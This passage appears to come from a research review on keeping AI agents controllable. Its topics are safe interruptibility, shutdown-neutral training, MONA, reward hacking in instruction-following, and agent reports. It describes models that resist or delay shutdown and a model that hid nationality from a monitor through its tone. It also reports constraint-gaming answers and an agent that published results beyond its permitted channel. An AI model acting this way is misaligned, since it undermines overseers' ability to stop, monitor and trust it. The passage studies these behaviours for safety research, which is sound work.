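| Snake | Hypervolume | 1.17 | 0.31 | 1.02 |
| Snake | Expected utility | 1.99 | 1.76 | 1.97 |
| Battle arena | Hypervolume | 1.33 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Battle arena | Expected utility | 2.31 | 1.65 | 1.69 |

In Snake and the battle arena, the agent with no preference setting did better on both metrics. But agents that were shown their preference weights never did worse than agents that weren't, so the loss in the battle arena seems to come from multi-objective training rather than steerability. However, this comparison favors the steerable agent, because both metrics count its good results even when they came from the wrong weights.

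### Learning from interruptions

An agent that follows a preference setting may still resist being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies agents that keep learning while people interrupt them. In its example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. An outdoor trip therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though its owner wanted the boxes brought in. Another robot might instead learn to disable its off switch.

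A safely interruptible agent learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again, so it neither avoids nor seeks interruptions. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, it doesn't treat an interruption as information about what people want. Orseau and Armstrong model the interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy. When somebody presses a button, a separate interruption policy chooses the agent's actions, such as standing still. Designers can override any agent this way, but what the agent learns from being overridden depends on its learning algorithm.

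Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that estimate Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) for any action a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

Here s′ is the next state. Suppose each trip is a separite episode, γ is 1, and going outside earns nothing in itself. Q-learning uses the value of the best action outside, which is carrying a box, so it values going out at 0 + 1 = 1. Sarsa uses what happens next, which is a shutdown half the time, so its estimate settles around 0 + ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. Sorting is worth 0.6, so the Q-learning robot goes out and the Sarsa robot stays in.

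Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in a finite world if the agent sees the full state, can get from any state to any other and keeps trying every action. Sarsa needs a small change to be safely interruptible, such as using the value of a next action drawn from the agent's own policy in its updates, instead of the value of the action forced by the interruption.

Safe interruptibility can lower the reward an agent collects. The Q-learning robot earns 0.5 per trip when it could earn 0.6 by staying in. Its owner may accept this, since the aim was to stop interruptions from changing what the robot learns about its job. The proof also requires the stop button to fail sometimes during training, because an agent that is always stopped in some situation never learns what to do there. One schedule that meets this requirement makes the button fail with probability c/log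 t at step t, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. If c is 1, the button fails 14% of the time after 1,000 steps and 7% after a million. A smaller c makes failures rarer but gives the agent less chance to explore.

The theory passed a test in a small grid world from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), where an agent could press a button to disable its off switch. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) reports that Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, allowed shutdown, while A2C learned to resist it. A2C is a policy-gradient algorithm, which adjusts the policy directly, as PPO does.

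This matters because developers often train language models with policy-gradient methods. *AI Safety Gridworlds* suggests that a simple modification can sometimes make these methods safely interruptible, but Thornley and colleagues say that the approach doesn't work with policy-gradient methods. They add that safe interruptibility only ensures that training never rewards an agent for avoiding shutdown, so the agent could still generalise wrongly and resist shutdown after training.

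### Making an agent neutral about shutdown

Thornley and colleagues propose a method that works with policy-gradient algorithms. They train an agent to achieve as much as it can in the time it has, without preferring to have more or less time. They call this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is a complete run from start to shutdown. The agent should reliably choose the best of several runs of the same length and choose at random between runs of different lengths.

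The main test used a small grid with walls and three coins, worth 1, 2 and 3. A run lasted four steps unless the agent entered a cell with a shutdown-delay button, which added four more steps. The most valuable coin the agent could reach was worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. An ordinary agent therefore learned to press the button nearly every time.

To prevent this, the researchers group runs into series of 64 and reduce the reward for lengths that the agent has already chosen often. In run i, a coin of value c earns

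λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here N is how many earlier runs in the series had the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, and λ is 0.9. Dividing by m means that the best short run and the best long run both earn 1 before the discount. With two lengths, an agent that always collects the best coin available would earn the following in its first four runs:

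| Run | Always long | Long, short, long, short |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 1.05 |
| Total | 3.70 | 4.11 |

The agent cannot tell which run it is in, so it cannot alternate on purpose. Its best policy is to choose each length with probability one half. Over 64 runs, this earns about 67 on average, while always choosing the long run earns 19.

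Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with each reward. They measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 for an even split between two lengths and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one. They measured usefulness by the share of coins the agent collects out of those available at the length it chooses.

| | Ordinary reward | Reward for neutrality |
|---|---|---|
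| Neutrality | 0.199 | 0.995 |
| Usefulness | 0.936 | 0.900 |

The neutral agents learned to collect coins about as fast as the ordinary ones, so the method required little extra training. It also worked when the researchers did not divide by m. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when the coin at one length was worth ten times as much as the coin at the other. However, an agent with an entropy of 0.5 chooses one length about 89% of the time, which is far from an even split.

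The usefulness score misses some lost performance because, as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out, it measures performance relative to the length of the run. An agent that takes the coin worth 2 in a short run gets the maximum score, although it could have had 3 by pressing the button. If later coins counted as much as earlier ones, a perfectly neutral and perfectly useful agent would collect an average of 2.5 per run, a sixth less than an agent that always pressed the button.

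Thornley and colleagues train the agent to delay its shutdown half the time, instead of avoiding the button altogether, because an agent that preferred short runs might try to get itself shut down, for example by behaving badly. They expect a neutral agent to act differently once it is in use, where an agent usually cannot choose exactly when it will stop and can only change the probabilities. Someone who is happy to let a coin toss decide has no reason to give anything up to bias the coin. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proves that POST and some other conditions lead an agent to ignore the probabilities of different run lengths when it decides what to do, so it would accept no loss to delay shutdown.

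But this argument applies only if resisting shutdown takes time or resources that the agent could have used on its task. Thornley and colleagues assume that it always does. An agent that could block its off switch without using any extra time or resources might still do so.

### Neutrality in larger agents

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) applied the same reward to neural networks and language models. The researchers trained networks with PPO and A2C for 100 million steps on many grids and tested them on new ones. On the new grids, neutrality was about 0.75 with both algorithms, compared with 0 for ordinary agents. Usefulness was also higher, at 0.74 with both algorithms, compared with 0.67 for ordinary PPO agents and 0.64 for ordinary A2C agents. The ordinary agents were more useful on the training grids, so the researchers suggest that random choices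 kept the neutral agents from overfitting to those grids.

Some of the early results for language models depended on the order in which the answers appeared. An update to *Towards Shutdownable Agents* dated 7 October 2026 reports the results of rerunning the experiments with larger models and answers in random order. Four models with 8 to 20 billion parameters trained on 2,048 written scenarios. In each scenario, the model chose when it would shut down and, in most of them, whether to deliver stronger or weaker work, but it did not do the work itself.

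The test scenarios tested whether a model would sacrifice work quality to delay shutdown, a choice it had not faced in training. In one, a model is preparing a case brief and has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, when the brief would score 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, when it would score 9. The model can spend time on a script that cuts the chance of an early shutdown to 25%, but the brief would then score 1 if shutdown is early and 7 if it is late. Writing the script raises the expected score from 5.10 to 5.50 but lowers the score for each shutdown time, so a neutral model would decline. A follow-up test used scenarios in which the expected gain was small. The table gives the share of answers in which the model chose to sacrifice work quality to delay shutdown.

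| Model | Main test, ordinary reward | Main test, neutrality reward | Small gain, ordinary reward | Small gain, neutrality reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

The training moved every model in the intended direction, but on the main test all four still accepted a loss to delay shutdown in at least about two thirds of their answers. The researchers added the small-gain test after noticing that the effect was largest when gains were small, so the bigger reductions on that test are weaker evidence than the main result.

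More random answers could also have lowered these shares, since random choice pulls any share towards 50%. But randomness alone cannot explain why Qwen's and Granite's shares fell below 50% on the small-gain test. For Gemma and gpt-oss, the control scenarios are better evidence against this explanation. The trained models still chose to delay shutdown in 95% to 100% of answers when doing so made the work better, but chose it in only 3% to 8% when it lowered both the quality and the expected score.

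Usefulness stayed at 0.99 or higher, but this score again omits what the model loses by accepting an earlier shutdown. In the case-brief scenario, declining to write the script lowers the expected score by 0.4, so someone who wanted only the best brief would prefer that the model write the script. The scenario is designed to make neutrality and task performance conflict, so the training cannot leave both unchanged.

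The researchers plan to test the method on agents that operate computers and websites. They acknowledge that POST alone would not stop an agent from creating other agents if that helped with its task at every possible shutdown time.

### Training agents to plan one step at a time

An agent can also escape control by taking an early action that lets a later one earn more reward, such as blocking a camera before cheating. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), by a team at Google DeepMind, removes the reward for such plans by training each action only on its immediate reward plus an approval score. An overseer bases this score on how useful the action seems for the future, without seeing how it turns out. The agent can therefore learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look good to the overseer.

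The researchers tested the method on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024, in two tasks with only two steps each. In one, the model earns reward first for writing correct tests for a program, then for writing a program that passes them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, followed by poor programs that passed them. With MONA, it earned less of the measured reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests. The researchers had told the model to be a "bad programmer" to leave room for training to improve it, so the size of the gain may not carry over to a model that is trying to write good code.

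In the other task, the model rewrites a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it from the rewritten text. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. In the constructed dataset, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its rewrites. It described a Welsh applicant's finances neutrally but raised doubts about an English applicant with exactly the same finances, and the monitor did not detect this. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it did about as well as possible without that information. Cash flow was the main clue left, so doing without the forbidden information lowered accuracy by roughly 30 percentage points.

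The monitor had little effect. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the results were much the same. But the source of the approval score mattered a great deal. When they replaced the overseer's judgement with the outcome of a loan decision made by a frozen copy of the model, the MONA model learned to hide nationality in its tone again. The score now depended on what happened after the rewrite, so a rewrite that leaked nationality scored higher.

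In the third environment, the grid with the camera, an agent trained with MONA did not learn to block the camera and push in a second box for extra reward. The researchers calculated its approval scores from a policy that already behaved correctly, but designers of a harder task would not have such a policy. When they added random errors to the scores, the agent needed to plan more than one step ahead to do the task well. Even with large errors, some planning horizons were long enough for the agent to do the task well but too short for it to learn to block the camera.

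MONA does not prevent cheats that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that looks up the expected answer to each test. The researchers also expect MONA to reduce performance somewhat, because an agent would have trouble learning a good strategy that its overseer did not recognise as good. Their example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo in its match against Lee Sedol, which experts took for a blunder until it turned out to be brilliant. In all three environments, the high-reward strategies that MONA prevented were cheats, so the experiments do not show how much MONA would reduce performance on a task where the best strategy looks like a mistake.

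## Experiments on language models trained by reinforcement learning

The language-model tasks in the MONA experiments had only two steps each, and the researchers designed them so that cheating would increase the reward. Developers train reasoning models on a much larger scale with a simpler reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. This training makes models much better at mathematics. Its apparent effect on how well they follow instructions depends on whether researchers compare separate models or one model before and after training.

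### Training on answers a program can check

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers train such models on signals that a program can check, such as whether an answer exactly matches a known number or whether code passes a set of tests. The model writes several answers to each problem, and the program scores each one 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compares each answer's score with the average for its group.

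Suppose the model writes eight answers to a problem and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so the correct answers score 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The algorithm makes the two correct answers more probable and the other six less probable. If all eight are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

The reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. If the user asks for a reply without commas, a correct answer full of commas still earns 1, and a wrong answer without any earns 0. Training therefore gives the model no incentive to follow the request, though it doesn't directly penalize following it either.

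The gain in capability can also be smaller than it looks. Tu and colleagues found that several widely cited improvements shrank or disappeared when the original model had the same number of attempts and the same version of the test. Some training also makes models answer questions they would previously have declined. On one set of factual questions, an ordinary Qwen model with 32 billion parameters left 2,492 unanswered, while a reasoning model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning left only 63. On the questions both attempted, accuracy was almost the same, at 17.4% and 17.1%. In a similar comparison of two DeepSeek models, accuracy rose from 27.5% to 34.6%. A supervisor who relies on a model to admit when it doesn't know something would lose that warning with both reasoning models, and only DeepSeek's would give more accurate answers.

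### Maths problems with instructions attached

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MathIF, a test of whether reasoning models follow instructions while solving maths problems. It has 420 problems, from primary-school exercises to competition questions, with instructions drawn from 15 types of constraint. A model might have to answer in Chinese, use only lower-case letters, avoid commas or finish with an exact phrase. A third of the problems have one constraint, a third have two and a third have three. A program checks each constraint.

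The strict score is the share of problems on which the model meets every constraint. The soft score gives partial credit, so a model that meets two of three constraints on a problem gets 67%. Neither score depends on whether the maths is right.

Qwen3-14B had the highest strict score of the 23 models tested, at 50.71%. Adding the constraints made most models worse at the maths. Qwen3-14B solved 71.43% of the problems without constraints and 64.29% with them, while a small model that had learned to reason by copying DeepSeek-R1 fell from 52.86% to 31.67%. All 23 models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are out of date as a measure of the best models, but the comparisons between kinds of training are more likely to remain useful.

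Fu and colleagues compared several ways of training four Qwen2.5 models on maths. In one, the models were trained to copy worked solutions from a stronger reasoning model, then trained by reinforcement learning. Another used reinforcement learning alone. The table gives the strict MathIF score and the average score on separate maths benchmarks, both in per cent.

| Starting model | Instructions: before | Copying, then RL | RL alone | Maths: before | Copying, then RL | RL alone |
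|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.00 | 7.86 | 9.52 | 1.21 | 12.54 | 14.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.95 | 7.62 | 10.48 | 13.59 | 32.82 | 28.39 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.28 | 7.14 | 8.33 | 18.91 | 24.71 | 24.88 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.76 | 8.57 | 7.85 | 20.68 | 40.65 | 32.61 |

In all eight cases, maths improved and instruction-following got worse, though most of the losses were small. Qwen2.5-7B initially followed every instruction on 67 problems, but only on 44 after reinforcement learning alone and 32 after both stages. Each of the other three models lost between two and nine problems out of 420, but they followed few instructions to begin with, so their scores could not fall far. The consistent direction of the change is better evidence of a trade-off than the size of any one loss.

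Fu and colleagues reduced the loss of instruction-following in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, by adding 0.1 to the reward when it marked off its reasoning with the required tags. After reinforcement learning with this bonus, the model followed every instruction on 61 problems, compared with 44 without the bonus, but its maths score was 24.80% instead of 28.39%. The bonus had nothing to do with commas or lower-case letters, so some of the benefit must have carried over from one kind of formatting to others. The bonus did not help the two models that specialised in maths.

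### Why better models can follow more instructions

Across the 23 models, those better at maths also tended to be better at following instructions. Spearman's rank correlation between the strict score and the share of problems solved without constraints is 0.84. Model size doesn't fully explain this, because the correlation is also positive within each size group: 0.61 for the nine smallest models, 0.96 for the seven of medium size and 0.86 for the seven largest. Several of the models are closely related, though, so they are not 23 independent pieces of evidence.

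This doesn't contradict the losses during training, because the models differ in much more than how much reasoning training they have had. A developer with better data and more thorough training in conversation may produce a model that is better at both maths and following instructions. Reasoning training can then lower its instruction score a little without wiping out that advantage. An invented example shows how this works:

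| Model | Maths | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| A, before reasoning training | 20% | 15% |
| A, after | 30% | 12% |
| B, before reasoning training | 60% | 45% |
| B, after | 70% | 42% |

Each model follows fewer instructions after reasoning training, but across the four rows the rank correlation between reasoning and instruction-following is +0.6. B is the better choice for a customer comparing the finished models, since it does better on both measures. But a developer considering more reasoning training for B should expect it to follow somewhat fewer instructions afterward.

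The correlation may also arise partly because a model needs some skill to follow the test's instructions, such as writing a solution in exactly three bullet points or without a single comma. The strict score therefore depends partly on capability, as goal sensitivity does, and MathIF doesn't distinguish a model that ignored an instruction from one that tried and failed.

The training recipe still matters a great deal. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B solved 65.48% of the unconstrained maths problems but followed every instruction only 15.47% of the time. The much smaller Qwen3-1.7B solved nearly as many problems (62.38%) and followed every instruction about twice as often (30.24%).

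Fu and colleagues also offer weaker evidence for a trade-off. They sorted the answers of four models by whether the maths was correct and whether the model followed every instruction, and few answers passed both tests. But few would pass both even without a trade-off. Qwen3-0.6B solved 32% of the constrained problems and followed every instruction on 28%. If the two were independent, it would do both on 9% of the problems, solve the problem but break an instruction on 23%, and follow the instructions but get the maths wrong on 19%. So the share of answers that passed both tests was small mostly because the model was bad at each.

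### Longer reasoning and forgotten instructions

Fu and colleagues suspect that models lose track of instructions because long reasoning puts so much text between the instruction and the answer. They sorted three models' answers by the length of the reasoning and found that the models followed fewer instructions when they reasoned for longer. Harder problems could explain this, since they call for more reasoning and the models also followed fewer instructions on them. So the researchers made one small model keep reasoning about the same problems by adding "Wait" whenever it tried to stop. Its soft score fell steadily as they repeated this.

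They also limited the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the same model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, could write in each answer during further reinforcement learning. Answers over the limit received no reward.

| Limit during training | Followed every instruction | Average maths score |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.14% | 36.13% |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.05% | 28.73% |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.43% | 36.32% |
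| 4,000 tokens | 16.91% | 40.03% |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.29% | 39.82% |

The shortest token limit made the model better at following instructions but worse at maths, and the longest did the reverse. The results in the middle of the table don't quite fit the consistent trade-off that Fu and colleagues describe. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the model gained 3.9 points in maths and followed every instruction on 71 problems, compared with 72 before. Raising the limit to 8,000 tokens reduced that number from 71 to 60 without improving maths. For this model at least, a moderate limit gave nearly all the improvement in maths with almost no loss in instruction following.

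If models fail to follow an instruction because it is too far from the answer, repeating it just before the answer should help. This raised Qwen3-32B's strict score from 43.81% to 59.29% but lowered its maths accuracy from 70.00% to 63.81%. The small DeepSeek model's strict score rose from 17.14% to 21.66%, but its accuracy fell from 31.67% to 22.38%. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B's soft score rose by less than one point, and its accuracy fell from 51.90% to 30.00%.

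Most users want an answer that is both correct and in the form they asked for. If correctness and obedience were independent, repeating the instruction would raise the share of such answers from about 31% to 38% for Qwen3-32B and lower it from 5.4% to 4.8% for the small DeepSeek model. Repetition improved the stronger model's obedience more and reduced its accuracy less. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this result is the opposite of what one would expect if capability made models harder to steer.

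The instruction was in the model's context throughout, so limited observation did not cause these failures. They resemble the failures in the foggy maze, where models had the dead ends on their map but didn't use this information.

Reasoning training also makes models worse at following instructions about how they write their reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* argues that this is good for oversight, because such models may be less able to hide signs of misbehaviour in their reasoning.

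### Rewarding models for following instructions

The obvious way to stop training from making models neglect instructions is to reward them for following instructions. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, did this with programs that check constraints, much like those in MathIF. They first showed that models had become good at a narrow set of familiar constraints. Many models score above 80% on an older test, IFEval, which uses 25 types of constraint. They wrote a new test, IFBench, with 58 other types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. A version of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 81.1% on IFEval but only 25.5% on IFBench.

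They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on the 25 old types and 29 new ones that do not appear in IFBench. The table compares the model before and after training. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model, and GSM8K is a set of primary-school maths problems.

| | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 |
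| After | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 |

Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model better at following instructions, including kinds it was not trained on, and in this case its maths performance hardly fell. The losses in the MathIF experiments came from what their rewards left out, so they don't show that reinforcement learning itself weakens control.

Reasoning did not seem to be the problem either. Pyatkin and colleagues also trained base models, which had not been taught to hold a conversation, with a template that made them reason before answering. These models did better on IFBench than models that started as chatbots. With Qwen2.5-7B, the base version scored 53.7% after training and the chatbot version scored 45.9%. The two versions also differed in their starting point and in how long their outputs could be, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. But it shows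 that a model can reason first and still follow instructions, if it is rewarded for following them.

The fall in the AlpacaEval score is a warning, however. In one case, a user asked for the price that would maximise a flower shop's profit, in an answer of at least 972 words that included "call", "shoulder" and other unrelated keywords. The trained model kept repeating the keywords and never worked out the price. The reward covered only conditions such as length and keywords, not whether the answer solved the user's problem.

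Pyatkin and colleagues added a second reward from a model that judges general quality. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, close to where it began, and the IFEval score stayed fairly high at 86.1. But the IFBench score fell back to 30, so the improvement on unfamiliar constraints shrank from 19.1 points to 4.5.

### Passing the check with a worse answer

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to satisfy constraints on their answers. They had GPT-5.6 Sol rate, from 1 to 10, how well each answer dealt with the underlying request. On average, the share of answers that satisfied the constraints rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while the quality rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96. This is the kind of reward hacking seen in small simulated agents, except that the proxy these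 models exploited was meant to measure obedience.

Some loss of quality is unavoidable. Nobody can write a good one-sentence summary in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet, so a model that starts to obey such an instruction will write a worse summary. This could explain part of the average 2.05-point fall in quality on prompts where the model failed the check before training and passed it afterwards. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model had already passed before training. Training made the model's answers to these prompts worse, even though it could already meet the constraint with better ones.

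The same pattern appears in more recent and much larger models. Yoon and colleagues tested frontier models on IFBench and had three other models from 2026 rate the answers. Every model they compared did well without constraints. Adding constraints lowered quality, most in the models that satisfied the most constraints. Without constraints, for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave an explanation that the judges rated 9.33. When it had to include exactly five numbers, it replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but was rated 2.00 for quality.

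These comparisons between frontier models don't isolate the effect of training. The OLMo 3 family of open models allows a closer test, because its developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs that Yoon and colleagues tested, the later version satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers. The developers had trained the models on other tasks at the same time, so training on constraints may not be the only cause.

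A model can score higher on IFBench while giving users less control, because a user who asks for an explanation with five numbers in it wants an explanation, not just five numbers. Yoon and colleagues checked this on three other benchmarks, which have more varied requirements and judge content as well as form. Models trained only on constraints beat their original versions in just 14 of 45 comparisons.

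The researchers' remedy, CALIF, adds a bonus for answers that the original model rates as plausible replies to the request without its constraints. To earn the bonus, an answer must be at least as plausible as the original model's own attempt to meet the constraints, but no more plausible than its reply when there were none. The upper limit is there because one model learned to repeat itself when the researchers simply rewarded plausibility. Repetition is easy to predict, so it scores well. The model's average answer grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, while quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

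| Average of five models | Constraints satisfied | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98% | 4.51 |
| Constraint reward alone | 44.93% | 2.96 |
| Constraint reward with CALIF | 34.64% | 4.59 |

CALIF achieved less than half of the gain on constraints but preserved answer quality. It also beat the original models on 40 of the 45 broader comparisons, which is better evidence of improved steerability than its constraint score.

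A stronger KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from the original, did not work as well as CALIF. Yoon and colleagues tested this on their smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, which satisfied 22.22% of constraints before training. With a penalty strong enough to preserve quality, the trained model satisfied only 23.00%, compared with 28.78% for CALIF at about the same quality. The penalty weakened the optimisation and so limited both the harm and the benefit, as the theorems on proxy rewards would suggest. CALIF's reward carried more information about the user's request, which allowed the model to improve further.

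### What one round of training leaves for the next

Developers usually train a model in several stages, so control also depends on whether a later stage can still change what an earlier one produced. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* by training two Qwen models on maths and on constraints, separately and one after the other.

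Unlike Fu and colleagues, they found that maths training improved instruction-following on average. One reason for the difference may be that they used IFEval, which contains ordinary requests instead of maths problems. Qwen3-8B-Base's average success rate on IFEval rose by 6.5 percentage points, but the share of prompts on which it succeeded at least once in 32 attempts fell by 9.8 points. Both models showed this pattern on both IFEval and IFBench.

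A model's average success rate can rise while its coverage falls. Suppose a model follows the instructions in one prompt half the time and those in a second prompt 10% of the time. Its average is 30%, and in 32 attempts it has a 97% chance of following the second prompt at least once. After training, it always follows the first prompt and never follows the second. The average has risen to 50%, but a developer who wants to reward the model for following the second prompt has no successful attempts to reward.

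Wei and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained on constraints first. The model became less likely to find the right answer to a maths problem within a given number of attempts, and it began to give an answer straight away instead of working through the problem step by step. Most of the change was in the first few words of its replies. When the researchers changed the opening, the model's chance of finding a correct answer changed too. This suggests that the model still had much of its mathematical ability but seldom started in a way that used it.

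Further training on maths raised the model's current score but did not fully solve the problem. At the start of this second stage, 33.6% of the maths problems had a mixture of right and wrong answers, and GRPO can learn only from such problems. After 20 steps, the model always answered 47.7% of the problems correctly and 50.8% incorrectly, so GRPO could learn from only the remaining 1.6%.

In the opposite order, training on constraints undid much of the progress in maths. A KL penalty could preserve that progress, but the setting that preserved it best also improved instruction-following the least. Wei and colleagues trained each version only once and say that their results do not imply a permanent loss of ability. They suggest that developers who want to correct a model later should check how varied its behaviour is, because a model can score well on average even after losing behaviour they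 will want to reinforce.

### Opposite instructions about shutdown

A model could follow every instruction about commas and keywords and still exceed its authority when it acts as an agent. Hoscilowicz tested instructions that matter more for safety. He used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios in which a model might propose to avoid shutdown, copy itself, escape monitoring or deceive people. He ended each prompt with a short suffix that either encouraged the model to finish its objective without interruption and keep the resources it needed, or required it to be transparent and accept being overridden. GPT-5.2 judged whether the reply proposed or endorsed the unwanted behaviour.

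The study compares Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters. The Base variants were not trained to follow instructions, the Instruct variants were, and the Thinking variants are optimised for longer reasoning. Steerability is the difference in the share of unwanted replies between the two suffixes.

| Variant | Suffix that encourages it | Suffix that forbids it | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
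| 4B Base | 65.91% | 23.53% | 42.38 |
| 30B Base | 60.00% | 25.35% | 34.65 |
| 4B Instruct | 71.83% | 4.23% | 67.60 |
| 30B Instruct | 81.69% | 2.82% | 78.87 |
| 4B Thinking | 81.69% | 9.86% | 71.83 |
| 30B Thinking | 73.24% | 4.23% | 69.01 |

The gap widens with size for Instruct but narrows for Base and Thinking, so the study doesn't show that larger models are generally easier or harder to steer. Base differs from the other variants by much more than the sizes differ from each other, so training in following instructions made more difference than having over seven times as many parameters.

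Hoscilowicz notes that the larger Instruct and Thinking models gave fewer unwanted replies when the suffix forbade them. But the percentages for these variants fit 71 scored answers, so the fall from 4.23% to 2.82% would be a change from three answers to two, and the fall for Thinking would be from seven to three. Even the wider gap for Instruct amounts to eight answers. Hoscilowicz warns against drawing conclusions from differences of a few percentage points. The figures for the smaller Base model are even less reliable, because 65.91% fits 29 answers out of 44, which suggests that the judge discarded many of its replies as nonsense.

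A wide gap is also not always desirable, because it grows when a model follows the suffix that encourages dangerous behaviour as well as when it follows the one that forbids it. The larger Thinking model has a narrower gap than the smaller one mainly because it followed the harmful suffix less often. It also gave fewer unwanted replies under the protective suffix. A developer would probably count both changes as improvements.

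Refusals also complicate the comparison. With the protective suffix, the larger Instruct model refused 19.72% of the tasks for safety reasons, and the smaller one refused 5.63%. A model that refuses a task doesn't avoid shutdown while doing it, but it doesn't do the work either. The models only wrote replies, so the study shows what they would propose, not whether they would let someone stop them during a real task.

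### Steering through a model's internal activations

A suffix works only if the model responds to its input text, but developers can also change the calculations inside the network. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does this by changing activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next.

The researchers first collect prompts that do and do not involve some concept, such as Shakespearean English. As few as 64 labelled prompts can be enough. At each layer, they train a small predictor to tell the two groups apart from the activations, then find the direction in which a change in the activations affects the prediction most. To steer the model, they add a multiple of this direction at every layer as it writes:

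new activations = old activations + ε × direction

The parameter ε sets the strength of the steering, and its best value depends on the concept and the model. Llama and Gemma models were steered towards particular human languages, programming languages and writing styles, and several concepts could be combined by adding their directions.

The same directions can help people monitor a model. In one test of detecting made-up information in answers, predictors based on the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were right 93.8% of the time, compared with 65.2% for GPT-4o, which read only the text. This method gives supervisors a source of information besides the model's replies, which show only part of what is going on.

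Hoscilowicz cites this group as finding that newer and larger models can be more steerable with some interventions. If that holds generally, it would count against the idea that control must collapse as models grow. But the comparison depends on how strongly the researchers intervene on each model and whether its answers remain useful, so a larger shift in behaviour does not by itself show better control.

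Steering by activations gives the most control to whoever has access to the network. This can be the developer or, if the model is open, anyone. Beaglehole and colleagues showed the risk by steering a Llama model towards harmfulness and Shakespearean English at once. The model wrote social security numbers in verse-like prose, and online verification services accepted the numbers as valid.

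## What developers and evaluators report about frontier agents

Hoscilowicz's models only wrote about what they would do. Developers and outside evaluators also report on frontier agents, which run programs, use websites and can work on one task for hours. These reports allow comparisons of how well one developer's successive models stay within their assigned tasks and permissions. OpenAI's 2026 models show no steady trend. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped more than GPT-5.5 in simulated coding work. GPT-6 Astra then overstepped less than Sol in most tests, but more in one test run by a British government institute. OpenAI shelved the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it was worse at staying within its authority.

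### Agents that keep trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one internal test, it was told to post its results only to the company's Slack, but it followed a benchmark's general instructions and published them on GitHub. OpenAI paused the model's internal use, trained it further and then restored limited access with more safeguards.

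Earlier models stayed within such restrictions partly because they gave up easily. A test that records only whether an agent stayed within a limit cannot distinguish an agent that accepts the limit from one that lacks the skill or persistence to get past it. Persistence also accounts for much of the new model's usefulness, and helped it solve a mathematical problem that had been open for decades.

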